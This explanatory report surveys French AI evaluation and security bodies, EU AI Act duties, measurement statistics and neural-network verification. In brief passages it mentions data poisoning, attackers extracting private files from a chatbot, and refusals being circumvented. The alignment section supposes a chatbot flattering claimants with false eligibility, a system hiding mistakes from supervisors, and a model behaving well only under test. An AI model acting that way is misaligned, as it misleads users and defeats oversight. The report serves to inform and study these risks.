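# AI safety and evaluation organizations in France

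## The French bodies and the terms they use

Several organizations in France test AI systems, protect them against attackers or study the harm they could cause. Four are public bodies: LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national computer science research institute; and PEReN, a government centre that gives technical help to the regulators of digital services. On 31 January 2025 the government grouped them as INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. Two offices steer it, according to LNE (2025): the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which serves the Prime Minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE). INESIA has no legal structure of its own, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute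 to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The private organizations are a nonprofit, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), and a handful of startups that sell tests of AI models.

Most of these people would say that they evaluate AI or work on its security. But they come from different fields, and a system can meet one field's standards without answering the questions that people in another field have about it.

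### One chatbot, four questions

A family-benefits office might put a chatbot on its website. The chatbot would run on a large language model that the office rents from a developer. It could search the official guidance and, once a claimant logged in, read their file.

Testing whether the chatbot answers correctly is a matter for metrology, the science of measurement. The tester collects questions to which benefits officers have already written the right answers, runs the chatbot on them and counts the errors. Each question is run more than once because a language model can answer the same question in different ways. Fifty errors in 1,000 questions give an error rate of 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, provided the sample resembles what claimants ask. LNE is the French body whose work is closest to this. It says it has specialised in AI metrology for more than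 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations, covering language processing, image processing and robots.

ANSSI deals with whether an attacker can subvert an AI system. Average performance is nearly useless for judging this, because a chatbot that handles 999 prompts in 1,000 properly is still insecure if someone can find the one that fails and reuse it at will. ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the field much as one would for any computer system, as the study of weaknesses and of the measures that guarantee confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. An attacker could break confidentiality by getting the chatbot to reveal a stranger's file, or integrity by inserting false guidance into the documents it searches. For ANSSI, AI systems differ from other systems because at least one component is a model produced by statistical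 learning. The training data are therefore part of the supply chain, and anyone who corrupts them also corrupts the chatbot that the public uses.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether the model that the benefits office rents could help someone do serious harm, whatever the office itself uses it for. They set the model tasks such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, or they compare how far novices get through a laboratory procedure with and without it. A refusal is weak evidence of safety, because a determined user may get round the refusal, and anyone who can download a model can retrain it until it stops refusing. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the most that the model can do.

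According to the press release *L'édition 2026 du rapport international sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), several companies launched models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices make biological weapons. The same year, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) finished in the top 5% of teams in a large cybersecurity competition.

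The nearest French body here is INESIA as a whole, whose programme for 2026 and 2027 includes work on systemic risks and on agents, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026). LeMagIT also observed that for the most serious dangers (offensive hacking, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats) outsiders generally have to take the developers' word. That looks about right for France but is a little too bleak for the world as a whole, since the British institute has tested some models before their release.

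Alignment research tries to understand and prevent AI systems acting against the intentions of their users or developers. Developers do not program a language model's aims directly. They train it by rewarding outputs that human raters or automatic checks score well, and it may learn habits that match their wishes in training but not elsewhere. The benefits chatbot might learn to tell people that they qualify when they do not, because claimants rate good news highly. A more capable system that can change files might hide a mistake from the officials who supervise it. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of LNE's answer sheet, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

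Experts differ sharply on how much this last danger matters. The first International AI Safety Report, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed loss of control over AI among the risks for which signs were gradually appearing, alongside AI hacking and biological attacks. Some contributors expected such risks to stay decades away, while others thought that AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

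CeSIA is the French organization closest to the alignment tradition. No public body has made alignment its main focus, though Inria may be moving in that direction. Its chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, said at a press conference in late 2026 that such questions require researchers to do very high-level work urgently, according to Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*. When asked which criteria to use to judge a model, he pointed to Bengio's report and said that the real issue was how to have "our own criteria", which suggests that Inria does not have them yet.

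PEReN doesn't fit neatly into any of the four traditions. It serves regulators, and one of its tasks within INESIA is to work with ANSSI to build an open library for checking software meant to detect AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

### Sécurité and sûreté

English-speaking specialists usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from a system's own behaviour or its misuse, and "AI security" to mean protecting the system against attackers. French engineers have a matching pair of words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*. ANSSI distinguishes them by whether an attacker is involved. It places wrong answers and hallucinations (fluent but false statements) under *sûreté de fonctionnement*, which it translates as "safety", and deals with them only where they make an attack possible. In one of its examples, a coding assistant produces vulnerable code without malicious intent from anyone, and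 an intruder later exploits it.

Outside engineering the distinction is weaker. Ordinary French uses *sécurité* for both ideas (road safety is *sécurité routière*), and writers on AI vary between the two words. The think tank Institut Montaigne called the new British, American and Singaporean bodies "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA", while Future of Life Institute (2024), an American nonprofit, called the same kind of body an "institut de sécurité" in its French recommendations. Bengio's first report has *sûreté* on its cover and *sécurité* in the header of the same page, and the 2026 edition switched to *sécurité*. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models has a chapter called "Safety and Security", which Enssib, the French national library school, lists as "sûreté et sécurité". A sample company policy from the American evaluation group METR, translated into French by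 a language model, reverses the two words.

The word "sécurité" in INESIA's name can refer to safety, security or national security. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, translates the name three ways on one page, as an institute to "assess and secure" AI, as one for assessing its "security" and as one for its "evaluation and safety". LNE uses "Security" in its translation but counts INESIA among the world's AI Safety Institutes in the same text. LNE also describes the institute's purpose as ensuring national security in the AI domain, and one of the two offices in charge of INESIA is a defence secretariat. It is hard to know whether anyone chose the word for its breadth, but it covers the work of metrologists, cybersecurity engineers and defence officials.

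The unclear terminology makes it hard to tell from a French programme's name what it tests. ANSSI reasonably wrote its definition to mark out its own work, and the definition clearly separates a chatbot's errors from attacks on it. Two other problems don't fit the definition well. A user who asks a sound chatbot for attack code is malicious, but his target is a third party and the chatbot stays intact. A model that misleads its own users involves no attacker, and "unreliable" describes it poorly. A French programme on *sécurité de l'IA* may therefore include a great deal of work on errors and attacks but hardly any on misuse or misleading models, and readers can find out only by looking at its tests. English names are no longer a sure guide either, since the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation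 des modèles d'IA* (2026) switches from *sûreté* to *sécurité* between its first two sentences, and gives INESIA's German partner a name that includes both terms, the "German AI Safety and Security Institute".

### Safety institutes and European law

An AI safety institute is a government body, or a group of them, that tests advanced AI models, develops better ways to test them and advises the state on its findings. It is usually not a regulator and cannot forbid a model's release. The idea spread from the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore all announced institutes by the end of that year, and Institut Montaigne judged that France was already late. The institutes then formed an International Network, which held its first meeting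 in San Francisco in November 2024 and presented the findings of a first joint test there, according to NIST, the American standards agency. France belonged to the Network from the start, although it did not have an institute until about two months later.

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By the time the members met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, they had finished a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators.

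Legal power over AI models comes from the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data), a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, examine a model itself, order the model's withdrawal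 from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. INESIA has none of these powers, but it can provide expertise to the Commission. France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to strengthen the AI Office with such expertise, though Alliancy noted that their declaration specified neither projects nor funding.

Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, for which the use matters more than the size of the model. The listed uses include recruitment, policing and decisions on public benefits. A chatbot that assesses whether a claimant is entitled to a payment would be covered, but one that only explains the benefit rules probably would not. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their work, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. When LeMagIT wrote about INESIA's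 plans, these obligations were still due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by other European safety laws.

### French AI policy and the idea of a foothold

Safety was never the main aim of French AI policy. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, distinguishes three phases. From 2018 to 2022, the state mainly sought to strengthen research and invested 1.3 billion euros. From 2023 to 2025, it aimed to spread AI through the economy. It budgeted 1.1 billion euros for this second phase, a third less than first announced, and had used only 35% of the money by the end of June 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced the third phase at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

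The government set out its priorities for that phase in the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025): computing infrastructure, talent, faster adoption and, last on the list, trustworthy AI. In the preface, François Bayrou, then Prime Minister, described a race in which France must not fall behind and presented public purchasing as a way to guarantee economic sovereignty. Towards the end, he mentioned INESIA as a means of creating trust. He also called it a first in Europe, although Britain already had a similar institute. The reasoning seems to be that people will not adopt what they do not trust, so the place of safety work in the strategy depends on its usefulness to adoption.

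Whether safety research is established in France depends partly on how many researchers study misuse or misalignment, whether their posts will outlast the current grant, and how much funding is available. The Cour des comptes counts more than 4,000 researchers who work on AI in France. In October 2026 Inria launched a 13.5 million euro programme to evaluate the security and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). That is a little over 1% of what the state had planned to spend on AI as a whole in 2023–2025.

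Access to models is harder to obtain. Sportisse wants closer relations with developers, but thinks evaluators must first earn them through scientific credibility and their own test benches. According to Alliancy's summary, evaluation will remain a utopian goal without information such as a model's parameters. Open-weight models ease this problem because anyone can download their parameters, but it remains for closed models.

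Influence on decisions is the hardest of the four to observe. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises evaluators with limited means to settle, before testing anything, which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. This advice in effect sets a standard for influence. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists to the Élysée on 9 November 2026 to discuss AI security. Such invitations have some value and are easier to get than influence, which by INESIA's standard would require a French evaluation result that changed what a ministry bought, what a developer released or what a regulator allowed.

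## LNE and the measurement of AI systems

LNE usually works on subjects such as air quality, health and nanotechnology, and it came to AI by evaluating language software. By about 2010, public bodies in France wanted to compare the speech recognition and translation programs that research teams were building. They needed an evaluator that had no program of its own in the comparison, and LNE took on the role. It organised or helped organise evaluation campaigns including Quaero, ETAPE, MAURDOR and TRAD. Every team's software processed the same unpublished data, and LNE scored all the results with the same metrics.

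One campaign, REPERE, evaluated systems for recognising people in video. Three consortia of French, Swiss and German organisations competed, according to IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse and LNE's subcontractor. One consortium included France Télécom and another included Inria's Grenoble centre, so LNE was already evaluating Inria's work about a decade before the government put LNE and Inria in INESIA.

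LNE's *Evaluating artificial intelligence* also mentions handwriting recognition and forensic voice comparison. In 2017 LNE built two tools for testing speech transcription. Datomatic organises recordings and transcripts into a reference database, and Evalomatic compares a program's output with those references. By 2019 LNE was also researching how to evaluate autonomous vehicles.

LNE's total of more than 1,500 evaluations in over 15 years averages about 100 a year, but LNE doesn't explain what it counts as one evaluation. Since a full test of a robot can take up to a year, many of the 1,500 were probably single runs of one team's software in a campaign. The total is good evidence of long practice, but it doesn't show much about how deeply LNE has studied any one kind of system.

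LNE's clients have changed along with its subjects. Private companies now pay LNE to test robots before putting them into public use, according to *Making the use of robots in our daily lives safer* by Ortec Group, an engineering company that worked on LNE's robot simulator.

### How an evaluation works

If the family-benefits office wants software to transcribe its phone calls, the tester first has to define the task and the operating conditions: French speech over a telephone line, callers with regional and foreign accents, children in the background, and a lot of benefits jargon. The office would learn very little from a program's score on recordings of radio newsreaders.

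The tester then builds the reference data by collecting real calls that the developer has never had. People transcribe the calls by hand under fixed rules (whether to write down an "euh", how to write a date). The developer must not see the recordings, because a program trained on them could score well from memory.

The choice of metric depends on which errors matter. In a forensic voice comparison, a false match and a missed match have such different consequences that the tester should report them separately. For transcription the usual metric is the word error rate. Scoring software lines up the program's output with the reference so as to need the fewest corrections, and counts three sorts of error: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). It then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

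WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the caller said "send the form before Friday" and the program wrote "please send a form Friday", it inserted "please", substituted "a" for "the" and deleted "before". That makes three errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 60%.

The tester then fixes the version and settings of the program, runs it, and estimates how much the score might have differed with another sample of calls. The tester also checks repeatability by running the test again under the same conditions, and reproducibility by having someone else follow the protocol with their own equipment. In *Artificial intelligence*, LNE promises both for the competitions it organises.

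Say the program makes 60 substitutions, 25 deletions and 15 insertions on 1,000 words. Its word error rate is 10%. A rival scores 9% on another 1,000 words, and the office is inclined to buy it. If each word is an independent chance to make an error, the 95% margin on the first score is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. The margin on the difference between the two scores is wider, about 2.6 points, because both samples contribute to it. The test therefore can't tell the programs apart. To bring the margin on the difference down to one point, the office would need roughly 6,600 words for each program. Even that is a bare minimum, since if the true gap is exactly one point, a test of that size will detect it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 13,500 words each.

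Errors cluster, because a program that has trouble with one caller's accent will have trouble for the whole call. Assuming independence therefore understates the margin of error. If the 1,000 words came from ten callers, with 100 words each, and errors had a correlation of only 0.05 within a caller, the margin on the first score would grow from 1.9 points to about 4.5. Adding callers would then reduce the margin much more than lengthening calls.

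Running both programs on the same recordings reduces the number of words needed, because a hard call is hard for both. Suppose that in every 1,000 words both programs get the same 80 wrong, the first gets another 20 wrong and the second another 10. About 1,150 words would then bring the margin of error on the difference down to one point, if clustering is not a problem. This is a good reason to give every team the same data, as the old campaigns did.

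The formula also counts inserted words, which don't correspond to any word in the reference, so the error rate isn't strictly a proportion and can exceed 100%. Human transcribers make mistakes too. And the metric treats all words alike, although omitting a "not" could deprive a claimant of a payment while omitting an "euh" is harmless. The stated margin would not reflect any of these problems.

### Certifying the developer's process

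A test result applies to one version of one system. LNE also certifies the way a company develops AI. It set up a working group of developers, evaluators and users in 2020 and drew up the certification standard with them. ActuIA, a French magazine on AI, reported that LNE had published a trial version, open for comment until 21 May 2021, and planned to publish the first official version at the end of June.

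According to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, the standard applies to machine learning in any industry and covers four processes. In design, the company turns a customer's need into specifications, including the legal requirements. In development, it produces a version ready for evaluation, and the auditors look at aspects such as the training and the quality of the databases. In evaluation, it checks that version against the specifications before release, using defined protocols and metrics. In maintenance, it makes sure the system still meets the specifications in use, because performance can decline. LNE audits the certificate holder again after 12 and 24 months, and the certificate comes up for renewal after three years.

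The first holder was a start-up called Axionable. Others include the road builder Colas and the DataLab of the bank Crédit Agricole.

The standard sets no requirements for the AI function itself. The maker of the speech recogniser with the 10% error rate could earn the certificate if it had set a target of 15%, tested the program properly and documented the result, while a competitor with a 5% error rate could fail because its records were chaotic. LNE's sales page describes certification more loosely than the standard does, as a way for developers to "guarantee the performance of their algorithms or systems". A manager at Colas says there that certifying "our Infracare solution" reassured potential customers, which sounds as if the product itself was certified. Crédit Agricole's managers say, more precisely, that their project method is certified.

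An auditor certifying a company's process can check that it has people and procedures for noticing if an AI system's accuracy later falls, which a one-off test can't show. A buyer would ideally want both a test and a certified process. LNE says it is the only organisation in France that offers testing as well as certification. It also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI as a whole.

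Many of the buyers seem to have had European law in mind. Axionable's president, Gwendal Bihan, told ActuIA that he expected binding rules within two to three years, and Crédit Agricole's managers call the certificate an essential step in preparing for the AI Act. Because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, companies that want a certificate mainly to prepare for the Act have less reason to hurry.

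### Robots in simulated rain

Robots and vehicles are harder to test than transcription software because their movements change what they sense next. A recording made in advance cannot cover both what a robot would see if it turned left and what it would see if it turned right. LNE therefore needs a test environment that responds to the system's movements.

LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023* describes three platforms at its Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Laboratory, LE.IA: Simulation, where both the machine and its surroundings are digital; Immersion, which puts a real machine in a simulated world; and Action, which uses a real environment with movable scenery. Another platform, LE.IA Data, continues the older practice of testing speech, text and image software on databases, according to LNE (2024).

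agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Immersion* explains the second platform. The robot stands on a conveyor belt in front of a 300° screen. Motion-capture equipment and the belt measure its movements and send them to the simulator, where a digital twin of the robot moves in the same way, and the simulator updates the picture on the screen. It can also replace the output of a real sensor with a virtual one. Testers use the room to see how robots react to rain, glare and obstacles, as Ortec Group describes.

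The simulator appeals to metrologists because it can produce the same glare at the same angle a hundred times, which is not possible with real sunlight. But a robot that copes with simulated rain may still fail in real rain if the simulator gets the reflections wrong. LNE faced this problem in PRISSMA, a project to design an approval scheme for AI in autonomous vehicles, in which it led three of the eight work packages. The aim of one, according to LNE, was to determine how much simulation the approval tests should include and how to certify the quality of the simulated tests. The aim of another was to choose which tests to run on tracks and test benches.

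The state helped pay for the laboratory, largely for industrial reasons. LNE announced in February 2021 that it had obtained government funding for the platform, according to ActuIA. ActuIA's *LNE presents its LEIA platform dedicated to the evaluation of artificial intelligence* described the project as a help to "Made in France" AI. Thomas Grenon, the head of LNE, later cited the completion of the Immersion platform as evidence that LNE could strengthen France's economic sovereignty. This kind of support gives LNE much more reason to run tests that help French manufacturers sell robots than to look for dangers that no customer has asked about.

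The EU has set up testing and experimentation facilities for particular sectors, and LNE also provides services through the one for farming and food, agrifoodTEF. For the service *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments*, a company first meets LNE's experts to agree on the strategy and procedure. LNE then runs the tests at Trappes, near Paris, and writes a report. The process takes three to twelve months, depending on how complex the machine is and how many things need testing.

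The EU project METRICS also applied the format of the old language campaigns to robots. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, each METRICS competition was to consist of three campaigns in the field and three on datasets, with an evaluation framework built on metrological principles.

### Models without a fixed task

All this depends on being able to specify what the system is for. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose language model, which people use for translation, tax questions, programming and many things its developer never thought of. A margin of error describes how a score would vary across samples from a population of tasks, and there is no agreed population that covers everything people might ask a model.

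The later steps are also harder. Developers train these models on much of the public web, so a published test may be in the training data. LNE's practice of using unpublished data helps, but it becomes expensive if every test needs new questions. An essay or a piece of advice has no single correct version, so the tester has to rely on human graders, who disagree, or on another model, which makes its own errors. Results may also not be repeatable if the developer can update a model without changing its name.

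Rare failures matter more than the average for misuse, as they do for attacks on a chatbot. If a tester tries 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses every one, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million such requests. This limit applies to real attacks only if the tester's requests resemble those of real attackers.

A model may score low on a test of dangerous capabilities because it can't do the task, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time. The score is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate with a margin of error on either side, and nobody knows how far above it the true capability lies.

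LNE's method works better on narrow questions that specify a task and its operating conditions. For example, a tester can measure how many of 50 particular programs a model can break into with certain tools and eight hours of computing time, but can't test whether the model is "dangerous" in general. If the model breaks into 25 of the programs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, before counting any doubts about the instructions. Someone still has to choose the programs and decide what score should cause alarm, because metrology alone can't settle either question.

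### The cyber risk contract with the AI Office

LNE now has a chance to work on this problem. Capgemini, a French IT services group, has announced that the European Commission's AI Office has chosen it to lead a consortium with LNE and the French consultancy Wavestone, according to Boursorama's *Capgemini choisi par Bruxelles pour un projet de sécurité face à l'IA*. The consortium will help the AI Office assess whether advanced models could assist cyberattacks. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists the dangers as automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing of exploits and orchestration of large attacks. It adds that the code of practice for general-purpose models did not specify how to test for these dangers.

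The work matches the cyber lot of a 2025 European Commission tender. In the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission asked for technical assistance with five kinds of systemic risk and a software interface for testing agents. For each risk, contractors were to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. A scenario might be a moderately skilled criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network, and the threshold would be the level of capability at which that becomes a serious worry. The contractors would then build tests that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a reference procedure and a reporting template. The AI Office could also order red teaming and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. The scope varies by lot.

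ITPro lists Capgemini's tasks as risk modelling, evaluation tools, compliance methods and on-demand assessments, but doesn't say what LNE will do. The reference procedure would be the natural task for LNE.

The whole tender was worth 9.08 million euros, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) put the cyber lot at 2 million euros, the largest of the six lots. Neither Boursorama nor ITPro gave the final price. Two million euros would be about a seventh of the budget of Inria's new evaluation programme.

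One reason for the AI Office to hire outsiders is that only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ITPro attributes the choice of private firms alongside LNE to speed, since they should be able to build and update penetration tests faster than state bodies could alone. It also suggests that the project could lead to compulsory technical audits before a model's release, though the contract itself does not require them.

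The obvious objection is that the consultancies make money from the models they will help to assess. Capgemini is one of four firms with multi-year partnerships to install OpenAI's agents in large companies. OpenAI promises these partners insight into its plans and access to its research teams (*Introducing Frontier Alliances*, 2026). In the same month, Capgemini (2026) announced a wider partnership with Google Cloud. It also builds products on Mistral's models, according to ITPro's *Capgemini and SAP are teaming up with Mistral*.

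Wavestone's earlier contract drew a similar complaint. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were taking the Commission to the European Ombudsman for hiring Wavestone and others to support the drafting of the code of practice. The groups pointed to Wavestone's business installing Microsoft's Copilot in French companies and argued that the Commission should reject contractors with a vested commercial interest.

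The worry seems reasonable, because Capgemini could lose work if the AI Office restricted an OpenAI model based on a Capgemini test. Its ties to several competing developers make it less likely to favour one of them, but all of them would benefit from thresholds that few models cross. However, the Commission would still make the decision, and it would be hard to find a large cybersecurity firm whose clients don't use AI. LNE has no comparable business in installing models, though it sells tests and certificates to developers. Giving LNE custody of the test data and the scoring would address part of the worry.

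The tender's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The partners include the French nonprofit SaferAI, according to SecureBio (2026), another member. Before the award, SamuelK, who works in EU procurement support, complained that such contracts go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork better than the subject, but that was too sweeping for this tender.

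In mid-2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the standards of independence and qualification that outside evaluators hired by developers should meet. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the selection of independent experts for the Commission's own evaluations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office may soon have another source of cyber tests besides the consortium. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reported that the Commission would launch a separate call for an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, which it expects to be working in 2027.

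## Public research on reliable AI since 2018

A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure may still fail up to 0.3% of the time, which is too often for an aircraft. Aviation authorities expect a fault that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without such a fault to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours.

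Makers of aircraft, trains and nuclear plants therefore also need arguments about how a component works. For ordinary software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and, in the most critical parts, prove mathematically that the program cannot do certain things. France was good at this long before modern machine learning. In the 1970s Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation, a way to calculate bounds on everything a program could do without running it on every input, and French researchers later applied it to Airbus flight-control software. The builders of Paris's driverless metro line 14, which opened in 1998, proved that its safety software met its specification.

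A neural network has no code to trace in this way. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "detect an obstacle at 200 metres". Manufacturers who wanted to use neural networks in critical functions needed another kind of evidence, and had good reason to work with public laboratories to find it.

In 2018, the state gave Inria the job of coordinating the research side of its AI strategy, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). The strategy created a few university-based AI institutes, and there are now nine such "AI clusters".

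### Toulouse and Confiance.ai

The cluster in Toulouse, where Airbus has its headquarters, is the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI). It specialises in "hybrid AI", which combines machine learning with models based on constraints and logic. For example, a neural network might propose a flight path, and a rule-based component would reject it if it came too close to another aircraft. ANITI reports more than 300 researchers, 19 research chairs, over 60 partners and 90 million euros in contributions to its budget. Only part of that money funds work on reliability. The research programmes it names cover physics simulation, the environment and health.

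DEEL, short for "dependable and explainable learning", is a project on machine learning that a certification authority could accept. It brings Toulouse researchers together with industrial companies and with researchers in Quebec. One of its methods is to build a guarantee into the network during training. DEEL's open-source library deel-lip trains networks whose scores cannot change by more than the input does:

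|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖

If such a network gives a camera image a score of 3 for "runway" and 1 for "taxiway", a change of size 1 in the image can lower the first score by at most 1 and raise the second by at most 1. No smaller change can reverse the decision. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so altering 10,000 pixels by 0.009 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of size 0.9 and cannot reverse the decision. The constraint can reduce accuracy somewhat, and it does not guarantee that the network classified the original image correctly.

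Confiance.ai involved a wider group of manufacturers, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, which worked with public research bodies from 2021 to 2024 on methods for using AI in critical products. Its aim, according to ActuIA, was to secure and certify AI-based systems. It was part of a government "Grand Défi", or grand challenge, on trustworthy AI for critical systems, which Institut Montaigne counted among the French strengths for building safe general-purpose AI.

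Institut Montaigne was partly right. Developers of language models would benefit from some of safety engineers' habits, such as listing hazards in advance, keeping records and adding a second barrier in case the first fails, but the engineers' methods of proof are much harder to transfer.

### Proving what a neuron can do

A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a single neuron

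y = ReLU(2a − b)

where a and b are sensor readings on a train, and the train brakes if y falls below 0.3. The engineers know that a stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. They want to be sure that the train will not brake for no reason.

Since a is between 0.4 and 0.6, 2a is between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest possible value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and y must be between 0.5 and 1.1. This proves that y stays above 0.3 for every pair of readings in those ranges. Testing could not prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs.

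The proof holds only if the sensor values stay within the assumed ranges. If ice on a sensor pushed b up to 0.6, y could fall to 0.2 and the train would brake. Setting the right ranges requires measuring how the sensors behave in winter.

CEA-List, the digital technology institute of the French atomic energy commission (CEA), has a tool called PyRAT for proving properties of neural networks. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), it provides strong mathematical guarantees against attackers who change the input data imperceptibly. For an image classifier, engineers might let every pixel vary by up to 1% of the brightness scale. PyRAT would then try to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score for every combination of these changes.

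An attacker could also stick a patch on a road sign. This changes a few pixels by a lot, so it is outside the ranges the proof covers. CEA-List's second tool, PARTICUL, is meant for such cases. It finds the parts that recur in a set of data and uses them to calculate a confidence score for new data. If most pictures of trains in the set had headlights and a windscreen, a picture with the headlights covered would presumably get a low score. A low score is a warning and does not prove whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. If engineers set the threshold so that 1% of normal images trigger a warning, a camera that takes ten images a second will trigger about six false alarms a minute.

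In April 2025, the pair of tools won one of two prizes in a defence ministry challenge on securing AI, which had more than ten entrants. CEA-List's entry dealt with attacks that make systems such as image classifiers give wrong answers. The other prize went to Prism Eval, a company that tests whether attacks can make language models produce dangerous content or reveal sensitive information.

### Why the proofs have not reached language models

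The calculation for the single neuron gave exact bounds, but this is rarely true of a whole network. Suppose that two neurons receive the same input x, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one result from the other:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

If a network subtracts one neuron's value from another that always equals it, the result is always 0. But a verifier that keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, here 0 and 1, loses the information that the two values are equal. It has to allow for 0 − 1 and for 1 − 0, so its bounds are −1 and 1. If the safety requirement is that the result stays below 0.5, the verifier cannot prove it, although no input violates it.

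This looseness can grow with depth. Suppose each layer takes two numbers, p and q, and passes on p + q and p − q, with both results staying in the range that ReLU leaves unchanged. Suppose also that p and q start with equally wide ranges. After two layers the first number is (p + q) + (p − q) = 2p. Its true range is twice as wide as that of p, but the interval method makes it four times as wide. The error doubles every two layers, so after 20 layers the bounds are 1,024 times too wide. Real networks are less regular, but the error grows with depth in them too.

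One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 shrinks the bounds in the first example to ±0.5 in each half, and using ten equal pieces shrinks them to ±0.1. This works well for a controller with a few sensors, but it is impractical for a 28 by 28 pixel image if every pixel needs cutting, since halving each of the 784 ranges gives 2^784 cases.

A better remedy is to carry the formula forward along with the bounds, so the verifier can simplify x − x to 0. But ReLU bends at zero, so no single straight-line formula describes a neuron whose input could be either negative or positive. The verifier can enclose the bend between straight lines, which loosens the bounds somewhat, or treat the two sides as separate cases. Thirty such neurons give up to about a billion combinations of cases. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them, but exact verification of ReLU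 networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

Large language models are hard to verify partly because they have billions of weights. Their attention layers, which determine how much each word affects the others, also multiply varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a sum with fixed weights. Text input adds another difficulty. Changing a pixel by 1% leaves an image looking the same, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody has a good way to define which of them a proof should cover.

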